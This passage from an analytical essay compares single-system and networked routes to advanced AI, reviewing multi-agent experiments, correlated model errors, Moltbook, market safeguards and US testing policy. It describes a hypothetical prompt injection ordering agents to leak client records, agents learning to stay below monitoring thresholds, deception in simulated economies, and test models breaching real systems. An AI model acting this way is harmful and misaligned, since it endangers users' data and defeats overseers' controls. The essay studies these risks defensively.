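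A company of AI copies counts as the single-system route because it has one owner, but it could fail like a single system or like a network. All the copies would share any flaw in the original. They could also get in one another's way, hide one another's mistakes or settle into habits that nobody chose. The owner does have an advantage over the operators of a scattered network, because it knows which machines to switch off.

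It is less certain that anyone at the company would be directing the copies. Suppose a million copies each make ten decisions an hour, and a thousand employees can each review sixty an hour. The employees would see 0.6% of the decisions. They could still set the overall goal and check samples, and they might use other AI systems to check the rest. But if the copies also chose the goals, and the employees approved every recommendation in the summaries they were given, nobody at the company would control the system it owned.

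## What experiments and working networks of agents have shown, 2010–2026

When a company's employees review a sample of its AI's decisions, researchers can measure whether the reviews help. They have also measured how well groups of people solve problems, how often models from rival companies make the same mistake, and what happened when more than two million AI agents joined a social network of their own.

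### Groups of people

In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and four colleagues reported that groups have a general intelligence, much as individuals do. They gave 192 small groups a series of mental tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in scores. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, this factor correlated at only 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members. Groups scored higher when members shared the talking equally and were good at reading other people's emotions. This was encouraging for supporters of a global brain, because it suggested that better communication could matter more than smarter members.

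The result has not replicated well. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies and found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had partly or completely failed. Across the studies, the factor correlated at 0.26 with performance on other tasks, so it explained about 7% of the differences between groups in that performance. Members' average IQ predicted performance even less well, but about 80% of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. *High-performing teams* cites Bates and Gupta's contrary finding that members' IQ explains around 80% of the differences in group intelligence.

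Woolley's study compared groups with other groups. Even if she was right that groups have a general factor of intelligence, that doesn't show that any group outperforms its own best member, which a global brain would have to do to overtake every individual system.

### People working with AI

Thomas Malone, one of Woolley's coauthors, has since helped to test whether people and AI do better together. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average result with AI was better than those of about 70% of people working alone.

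However, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also included the AI working alone. In these, the human and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. An earlier analysis by the same three researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found the same pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the earlier analysis, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the human, and 0.54 worse when it was the AI. Presumably people sometimes overruled an AI that was right.

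This weakens the hope that a network would keep people because it needed them. If a human partner makes a strong AI's work worse, the employer has a reason to remove the human, as the companies in Critch's story did. The prospects look better when people and AI do different parts of a job. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments that divided the work this way, though they can't say whether the division caused them.

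The average also hides wide variation between experiments, and published experiments lag behind the latest models. Because ordinary experiments contain no disastrous orders, task scores don't capture the main safety reason for having a human reviewer. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they stop one such order.

### A debate inside one model

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas based their description of a debate inside single reasoning models on an experiment that two of them had helped to run. In that experiment, reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary language models. Another AI then marked signs of conversation in the reasoning.

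The reasoning models' answers read much more like a conversation among several people. On the same problems, and after adjusting for the length of the answers, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than the ordinary model it came from to pose a question and answer it. It was also 21 points more likely to switch to another point of view and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. In one chemistry problem, the marking AI identified five voices, including a sceptical one that kept rechecking assumptions.

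To test whether this talk helps, the researchers used a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found an internal feature that becomes active at words such as "Oh!" in conversation, and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. One puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it reduced accuracy to 23.8%.

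They also trained a small model by rewarding correct answers and proper formatting. It began to question and contradict itself more, although it wasn't rewarded for this. Copies first trained on example dialogues learned faster, reaching about 38% accuracy after 40 training steps, against 28% for copies first trained on monologues about the same problems.

Evans and colleagues conclude that this conversational structure causes reasoning models' advantage on hard problems, but their experiments support a weaker claim. They artificially strengthened one feature in one fairly small model and tested it on one kind of puzzle, and their training tests used models with only three billion parameters. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results and abandon bad approaches more often, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit came from arguing and how much from checking.

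The voices in a debate of this kind all come from the same set of weights, so they are not a network of independent minds. A fact missing from the weights is missing from every voice, and if training has given the model a harmful goal, its inner sceptic may well share it. The voices also have no property, secrets or allies of their own, so none can refuse to cooperate with the others as a rival company or a foreign government can. If anything, the study favours the single-system route, because it suggests that one system can get some of the benefits of a group without sharing power.

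### One agent or several?

The fairest comparison of single agents and teams gives both the same resources. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave the single agent and the teams the same tools, instructions and total computing. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. In centralised teams, a coordinator handed out the work and checked it. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with one another. Hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

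| Task | Single agent's average score | Best kind of team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid | −2% | −15% |
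| Planning in a game | 56.8% | Hybrid | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. The average change over all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%, but adding agents made a large difference on particular tasks.

Financial analysis suits a team because agents can work on its parts at the same time, as in Tomašev and colleagues' example for the patchwork hypothesis. The planning tasks came from the game Minecraft, and each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three steps. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see both, and used up its computing on messages.

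Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. If this pattern continues, each new generation of models will make teams unnecessary for more of today's work, though people will probably also give the models harder work. The study used models that are now old and teams of no more than four agents. A worldwide network could use far more computing than any one agent, an advantage that this experiment was designed to remove.

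*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) tested two ways for agents to share information and found no detectable difference from not sharing. On the same test, setups that should have performed equally well differed by −3 to +18 percentage points, so a reported improvement of five points from teamwork could easily be chance. Outright failures are more damaging evidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues found failure rates between 41% and 87% in multi-agent systems, mostly because of unclear instructions, misunderstandings between agents and missing checks.

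### How mistakes travel between agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused; the share of tasks that ended in failure rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Centralised teams contained errors better on both measures because the coordinator could catch a mistake before it reached the final answer. This weakens the case for a network with nobody in charge, since errors got through most often in teams where nobody checked anyone else's work.

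Agents later in a chain are poor at catching earlier agents' mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe a study by Barrak of a three-agent chain, in which one agent planned, the next carried out the plan and the last criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. Other researchers have found that debates between agents can suppress dissent. These findings are weak support for Goertzel and Pitt's hope that a community of AGIs would correct a member that went astray.

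The shape of a network affects how fast a false belief spreads. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats an error somewhat like an infection. Early on, the number of agents with the error is multiplied each round by about (1 − δ) + βρ, where β measures how readily the error passes along a link, δ how readily agents recover from it, and ρ how densely the network is linked. If every agent has links to *k* others, ρ equals *k*. The error spreads if βρ is greater than δ and dies out if it is smaller.

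In experiments, errors quickly reached nearly every agent in densely linked groups and in groups built around a hub, but spread more slowly in decentralised ones. Other centralised teams have done well, and the difference is probably what the hub does. A coordinator that checks each message can stop an error, but one that only passes messages on will send the error to everyone. Goertzel proposed putting an AGI at the centre of a global brain, where it could either stop errors or spread them.

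### Do rival companies' models make the same mistakes?

The five-system calculation showed how much of a network's protection a shared flaw can remove, but it used a made-up size for that flaw. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often real models make the same mistakes. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

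Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this trend has continued, the most capable members of a network may also be the most alike, even though the network would rely on them to restrain one another.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of this difference is legitimate, since an applicant who is unsuited to the job should do badly everywhere. The rest shows, on a small scale, how applicants rejected by one system can be rejected by all of them without any agreement between the employers.

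*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent votes a panel of models provides when their errors overlap. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The equivalent number of independent votes is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0.39, the nine judges provided about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would hardly help, because the number of independent votes can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

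On the main test, a majority vote of all nine judges was right 72.0% of the time. The best judge alone scored 71.8%, and nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Human annotators did better by the same measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. The comparison favors people, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. Still, it suggests that a person may be worth including in a network because they make different mistakes, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

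Other tests gave similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one was right.

Engineers have long hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the classic test, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that programs by different human programmers fail together more often than they would by chance. AI-written programs have the same problem. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues found that a majority vote among five of them gave less than half the reliability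 gain expected if the programs had failed independently.

Even these figures may understate the danger, because most of them compare models two at a time. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and knowing whether one is wrong tells you nothing about whether either of the others is. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong an eighth of the time. If the number of wrong models is always odd, all three are wrong a quarter of the time, and if it is always even, they are never all wrong. Comparing the models in pairs would give the same results in all three cases.

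Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind across 67 models from 21 providers. The models all missed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the share predicted by their pairwise overlaps. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. A network that chooses among its members' answers can't solve a problem that every member gets wrong.

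Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might think. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, they both accept a share *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 20%, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping *r* at 0.36 but lowering *p* to 15% reduces them to 6.8%, so more accurate models can help more than more varied ones.

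Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, one for pairs of models from the same family and the other for pairs from different families, by reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. The mixed pairs shared slightly fewer false beliefs by that method, 8.9% against 9.8%, but slightly more by a second method. Variety does have some value, since Chen found that among models of similar quality, a varied group did better than repeated answers from one model.

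These figures don't measure the chance that all AI systems will become dangerous together. Two models can share a misconception about Colombian law without sharing a tendency to deceive people. But similar data and training methods probably produce some similar tendencies, and a deceptive system might exploit a weakness that every checker has. The evidence is strong enough to reject the default assumption that AI systems fail independently. Anyone who relies on a network of them for safety needs to show that its members fail separately in the ways that affect safety.

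### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Moltbook is the closest example so far of a large, open society of AI agents. It opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where only agents were supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watched. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model work as a personal assistant on someone's computer. OpenClaw gives the agent a memory and a repeating cycle of actions, so it can return to the site and post without a new instruction each time. Agents wrote about their tasks and about "my human". *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) records that some observers saw a possible "liftoff" moment. Evans and colleagues called Moltbook and OpenClaw "embryonic glimpses" of a future with billions of interacting minds.

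Moltbook's size was misleading. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces the site's homepage, which listed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. By those figures, more than a million agents had never written a post.

Nobody knows how much of the activity was autonomous, so the more striking posts are poor evidence of what agents do when left alone. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that no humans took part in the interaction, but *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says only that agents "may operate autonomously". An agent registered with an API key, a kind of password for software, and did not have to name a human operator. A person could write a post and send it with an agent's key, or tell an agent exactly what to say. Even an agent that chose its own words had an owner who had set it up and could shape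 its character.

Moltbook's security was also weak. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz that an exposed Moltbook database had revealed millions of API keys. Anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. The agents ran on many owners' computers, but they all depended on one website, so one mistake there exposed them together. Meta bought the site in March 2026, which shows that one company can control the meeting place of a network that looks distributed to its members.

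A different danger with OpenClaw is that an assistant with access to its owner's files may follow instructions hidden in a stranger's post. On a site full of such assistants, an attacker can target many of them with a single message.

The most careful test of Moltbook's intelligence, *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), found almost none. Agents posing as ordinary members posted tasks on the site. The hardest were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection designed to be too hard for the best models. About 98.4% of these questions received no comments, and discussions reached the right answer on 0.14%, or about three. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%.

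The few discussions that started were of little use. Of 111 comments on 35 questions, 76.5% were superficial or irrelevant. When the researchers removed any direct answers and showed the discussions to nine models, three models did better on the questions, five did worse and one stayed the same.

Easier tasks showed that the agents could combine information but had failed because they rarely took notice of one another. Li and colleagues posted 103 school arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments, so that an agent had to read several to find the answer. Ninety-three of the problems got no response, but 11 of the 12 comments that attempted a solution were right. In a third test, agents only had to continue a count, for example by replying "six" to "five". Of 50 posts, 35 got no reply, and only six of the 17 replies followed the sequence.

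The low response may partly reflect the questions, since an agent looking for popular topics has little reason to answer a stranger's exam question. But Li and colleagues also found that discussions of ordinary posts, even popular ones, rarely went beyond one round of replies. Attention was also extremely unequal, with the top 10% of posts receiving 96.64% of all upvotes in one study reviewed in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026).

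Mayer-Kress and Barczys proposed in 1995 that intelligence appears once enough minds have fast enough links. Moltbook's failure counts against this idea, because Moltbook had both but nothing made its members work on a problem together. Wikipedia's readers, by contrast, can see on a shared page what still needs fixing. A better-designed network might do far more with the same agents, so Moltbook's failure is weak evidence about what a patchwork of agents with money, contracts and a good orchestrator could do.

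*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for about a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted their communities' norms and enforced them on others. This gives some support to the hope that AIs could police one another without a central authority. But the value of such policing depends on the norms, because the same pressure that discourages fraud in one community could spread a false belief or silence a useful critic in another.

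Agents on Moltbook also had little to fight over, since losing an argument there had almost no consequences for an agent's owner. Real markets provide stronger motives, as suggested by the rise in German petrol margins after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Polite behaviour on a discussion site is therefore weak evidence about how the same agents would bargain over a factory or a power supply.

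### From a few agents to a planet

A network can change its behaviour suddenly as it grows, so a small trial may give false reassurance. In the model of spreading errors, if β is 0.05 and δ is 0.3, an error spreads only if ρ is greater than 6. In a network where a hub is linked to *n* other agents, ρ is the square root of *n*. With nine other agents, ρ is 3, and the number of agents with the error shrinks by about 15% a round. With a hundred, ρ is 10, and the number grows by about 20% a round. The agents are equally careful in both networks, but engineers who tested only the smaller one would conclude that errors die out.

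Rare failures are another problem of scale. If a thousand independent trials produce no disaster, we can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 0.3% per trial. A million groups each doing the same job once a day could still cause up to about 3,000 disasters a day. The teams in Kim, Gu and colleagues' experiment did each kind of task at most a hundred times in each setup, enough to compare average scores but far too few to find a failure that happens once in a million runs.

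Some dangers also take years to develop. The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would take place over decades. The *MoltNet* data cover one month, and people could close the site without losing anything they needed. Laboratory sessions with groups of people last an hour or two, and no such trial is long enough for people to forget how to manage without AI.

Participants may also behave differently when they have more to gain. An agent that would gain from deceiving its checkers once it controlled real resources might have no reason to do so in a test, and a capable agent might recognise the test. Researchers also can't compare the results with a second Earth that has no network. They can make trials larger and longer and give agents real stakes, but a trial large enough to settle the question would expose people to some of the danger being studied.

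## What would make either route safer

People will have to choose safeguards before anyone knows which route the world is taking. Most AI safety research assumes a single system whose developer can test and correct it. *Distributional AGI Safety* argues that general intelligence may first appear in a patchwork of agents, and it adds a plan for making a whole market of agents safe.

### Four layers of defence for a network

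Tomašev and colleagues want several imperfect safeguards between a mistake and a disaster, an approach engineers call defence in depth. The first layer is the design of the market where agents buy and sell work. The second is a set of minimum standards for each agent, including resistance to manipulation and a working off switch. In the third, people and software monitor the market for problems the rules don't cover. The outermost layer consists of laws, insurance and international agreements.

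Insulation, part of the first layer, means keeping the market separate from the open Internet, real banks and critical infrastructure. An agent that needed a company's accounts would request them through a gateway the market's operator had vetted, and a person would approve any payment, message or program before it took effect outside. Complete insulation would be safest, but a market that affected nothing outside it would be of very little use. Every useful channel could also let a dangerous agent out, a conflict that Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem.

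Reputation works only if an agent can't escape a bad record by registering under a new name. Each agent, and any agent it helped create, would therefore have an unforgeable digital identity linked to its owner's verified legal identity. An agent would also deposit a bond before taking a high-stakes job, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence.

The bond has to be large when cheating is hard to detect. Suppose an agent's owner would gain *G* by cheating, and the market catches a cheat with probability *p*, takes back the gain and keeps the bond *S*. Cheating pays on average if (1 − *p*)*G* is more than *pS*, so the bond must be at least *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*. For a gain of $1,000, the minimum bond is $1,000 if the market catches half of all cheats, $9,000 if it catches a tenth, and $99,000 if it catches one in a hundred. Only large companies could afford many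 $99,000 bonds, so poor detection would tend to concentrate the market. No bond would deter an agent that expected to take over the market.

Every transaction and the main reasons for it would go into an audit ledger that allows additions but no deletions. Each entry would contain a short code calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who altered an old entry would have to alter all the later ones too. Investigators could trace a harmful result back through dozens of agents to the decision that started it. They could verify that nobody had changed the record, but not that an agent had given its true reasons.

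To limit fast-growing clusters, monitoring software would map which agents exchange work. Warning signs include the formation of a permanent core, a rising share of the market's computing power, an agent that creates new agents very quickly, and a sudden jump in test scores. The operator could then quarantine the agents involved, cap their resources or, in an emergency, switch off the tools that let agents modify themselves. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact thresholds secret and change them, because a capable agent would learn to stay just below a known limit. The caps, like Omohundro's limits on resources, would have to cover coalitions too.

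### One transaction through the layers

Suppose an investor deciding whether to buy shares in a company hires the four agents from the patchwork example. Agent A, the coordinator, deposits its bond and accepts a contract that sets a budget, a deadline and the data it may use. Agent B asks the gateway for the company's filings and recent news. One news page contains hidden instructions for agents to send their clients' records to an outside address.

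The gateway's filter should remove the text. If it doesn't, B's defences should detect the trick. If B is fooled, its registered role lets it search for news but not open client records, so the market blocks the request. The blocked request alerts the monitoring software, which detects that the same page has fooled forty other agents in the past minute and slows down all the search agents until a human overseer has looked into the problem.

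Meanwhile, agent C extracts the figures and agent D calculates the trends. An AI judge compares the finished report with the contract and releases the payment. The investor reads the report and approves the purchase before any order reaches a real stock exchange. If the records had leaked, the ledger would show which agent sent them, and that agent's owner or insurer would have to pay.

The layers would work well here because the attack broke a rule. They would be less effective if ten thousand investors hired the same four agents and received the same honest advice to sell. Every transaction would pass every check, but the price would still collapse. Only market-wide monitoring and an automatic pause, like the one that ended the worst of the 2010 crash, would be likely to help.

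### Would the layers fail separately?

Tomašev and colleagues expect the layers to be robust if they mostly fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets through. But if 2% of attacks exploit a weakness that all four share, about 2% get through, or 200 times as many.

A shared weakness is quite likely, because AI models would do much of the work in several layers, including filtering messages, judging contracts, watching the market and playing the attacker in tests. Models from rival companies often make the same mistakes, so a message that deceives the agent might also deceive the judge and the monitor. Simple controls, such as a spending limit or a fixed list of permissions, are crude but valuable because they don't interpret anything, so clever wording can't get around them. Attackers would have to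 find a software bug or bribe an employee, which are different kinds of failure from a deceived model.

### Who would run the market, and who would use it?

Somebody has to keep the register of agents, set the thresholds and order the pauses. A private operator that earned a fee on each transaction would lose money whenever it paused trading. A government operator could watch all its citizens' business or shut out its opponents. Tomašev and colleagues propose several independent overseers. They acknowledge, but do not solve, the risk that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture the central machinery and turn it into a weapon.

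A market whose operator can expel any member is no longer a global brain in Heylighen's sense. The plan makes the distributed route safer partly by making it less distributed. That may well be worthwhile, but it means a safe network needs some of the trustworthy authority that a single system needs.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network may be easier to govern than one AGI, because people can regulate visible transactions between agents more easily than the hidden reasoning of one mind. This is an advantage as long as agents pass important work to one another. It will shrink if individual agents keep taking on longer tasks, since a job that one agent finishes alone produces no transactions to inspect.

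Insulation is the part most exposed to commercial pressure. A market with ten million transactions a day would need about 21,000 people working eight-hour days to check each transaction for one minute. An operator that skipped the checks would be cheaper and much faster. OpenClaw's users already readily connect agents to their own files and to strangers' messages. Even deliberate insulation can fail by accident. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, because a configuration error had connected what should have been a simulation to the Internet.

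Each safer agent faces the same pressure. Suppose certification adds $2 to the cost of a job, while an uncertified agent has an extra one-in-10,000 chance of doing $100,000 of damage, an expected loss of $10. If the victims bear that loss, the uncertified agent is $2 cheaper and attracts the customers. If the law makes owners insure against it, the certified agent is $8 cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want liability rules, and insurers who charge risky agents more or refuse to cover them. This could work for ordinary harm, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed most of its customers.

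Restricting agents' access to dangerous things may be more realistic than confining the agents. A government can't easily stop people from running agents at home, but it can require banks, power companies and laboratories to refuse orders from agents without a verified owner. These institutions already have inspectors and a great deal to lose.

### AI systems that check one another

Evans and colleagues also put institutions ahead of individual agents. Developers now align models largely by having people rate their answers, which the researchers compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt this can scale to billions of agents and propose "institutional alignment" instead. A courtroom works because judge, lawyer and juror are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Agents would likewise have roles with set duties, and those in different roles would check one another.

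Evans and colleagues conclude that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring system for bias, and a court's AI might check whether another branch of government's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Companies' systems could also check the government's. Without such help, regulators would have little more than spreadsheets for overseeing AI trading systems.

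The principle is sound, but who fills the roles matters more than Evans and colleagues allow. A judge is useful partly because neither side pays the judge's salary. If the company and the labour department rented the same model, the auditor might share the company's bias and fail to flag it. Governments could test for this by planting known violations in hiring records and checking whether an auditor from the same developer finds fewer of them than an auditor from a different one. An audit also changes nothing unless a human court can act on it. Evans and colleagues expect people and AIs to share these institutions, but they don't specify which roles people must keep.

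*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a more technical version. Ruan objects that a typical agent plans its own work, carries it out and then judges the result, a combination of powers that nobody would allow a government department. The paper would instead split each job into legislation, execution and adjudication. In a cross-border payment, one group of agents would write the limits into a contract that software enforces. Another would prepare the payment inside protected hardware. A third would check the result before any money moved and refer disputes to a voting body on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single computer controls.

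Ruan has good evidence that agents need outside checks. In one security benchmark, an average of 84.3% of mixed attacks succeeded across ten realistic settings. In a simulated economy, 31.4% of the agents turned to deception during crises, although nobody had rewarded them for deceiving, and the deceptive agents gained wealth much faster than the honest ones. But these results don't show that the proposed solution works. The payment example is a design on paper, and it relies on a blockchain and a digital token from Ruan's own organisation, the NetX Foundation.

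Ruan concedes that the design needs more theory to explain when people would accept the voting body's decisions as legitimate. If votes followed token holdings, the richest members could buy control of the judges. The separation of powers could also fail to expose an ability that no single job reveals. One group of agents might design a component, a second buy the materials and a third assemble them, each under a valid contract. An adjudicator who saw one contract at a time would approve all three. The design would therefore still need something like Tomašev's monitoring of the whole network.

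### What a single system would need

On the single-system route, alignment has to be reliable before the system becomes dominant, because afterwards nobody could correct it without its cooperation, as with the AI Nanny. Developers can only test the system while it is weaker and hope that the results carry over. Even if it behaved well in tests, they would need to understand its internal workings well enough to tell whether it did so because of its goals or because it was being watched.

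Developers of a single superintelligent system might increase its powers in small steps and study each one, but this takes time. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling at the rate METR reported, then by the end of a six-month evaluation the newest model will handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as the tested model can. Anthropic stated that its Claude models already wrote over 90% of its code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI which builds its own successors with too little supervision could advance faster than people's ability to control it. A developer that took this warning seriously would have to slow down just when its lead was most valuable.

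### Outside testing in the United States

Developers have an interest in passing their own tests, so outsiders need access too. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump directed agencies on 2 June to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

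This leaves two large gaps for the single-system route. The tests that decide coverage measure cyber abilities, so a model that was deceptive but poor at hacking might escape review. The 30-day period also depends on a planned release, so it would not apply to a model that a company kept for its own research, even though such a model could do more than any other to help the company dominate.

Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The government moved to compulsion on 12 June, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary because it apparently followed one report of a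 way round the models' safeguards rather than a formal test or agreed threshold. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified.

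The administration completed the framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about it, as Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then withheld key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the public didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

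Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass. There is less reason to keep the rules secret. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or ability, so that developers know when a review applies to them. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully impose a licensing system without statutory authority, and the order cites none.

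Abuse is a plausible danger. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names its own party a "trusted partner" before an election and excludes the other. It wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and possibly to give itself the power to overrule the president. The James Madison Institute, from the other side of politics, warns that any such choke point will become a political tool. Both are right that a tester who can stop a superintelligent system can also decide who gets to use it, so outside testing makes the single-system route safer only if someone can also restrain the tester.

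### Who should have authority over it?

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should keep that authority. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument for doing so is that if AI can prevent deaths more reliably than people can, keeping people in charge leads to more deaths, just as keeping human drivers would if self-driving cars were proven safer. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejected any "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted people to keep "agency over the future".

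Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as designing a drug. Amodei also accused rivals of adopting slogans about human control while building much the same products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

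None of these leaders publicly defended a complete handover, and the report of a consensus at Anthropic rests on unnamed sources. Amodei's distinction is clear for driving a car or writing a constitution, but less clear for tasks in between. In 2024 he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values, which most people would call governing. The Straits Times noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. AI can also end up governing by doing thousands of separate tasks. If it decides every benefit claim, loan and parole request, officials may still make the laws but have little influence on how people live.

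Democratic control also raises the question of which country's voters would have that control. A superintelligent system in California would affect people in Brazil who have no vote there. At the United Nations in September, Altman called for international oversight as well as human control. In December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed ten principles for a human-centred approach to AI. A pledge can commit companies to good aims, but it doesn't give outsiders the power to overrule them.

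Real shared authority would need a physical or cryptographic lock that several parties have to open together. Suppose nine keyholders from different countries and institutions controlled a system. Any three could pause it, but seven would have to agree before it received new powers. If each keyholder had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance of seven or more being corrupt would be about three in a million. The chance of at least three being corrupt, and so able to pause the system maliciously, would be about 5%. This imbalance makes sense if a pause does less harm than an unjustified expansion. The scheme works only if the keyholders have separate sources of funding and the system can't bypass the lock or persuade them to open it. The lock can protect an aligned system from its owners, but the system would still have to be aligned by other means.

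### Five hazards on the two routes

Many safeguards are worth having on either route. But for each of the main hazards, some measures would make one route safer and the other less safe.

| Hazard | Helps on both routes | Helps a single system at a network's expense | Helps a network at a single system's expense |
|---|---|---|---|
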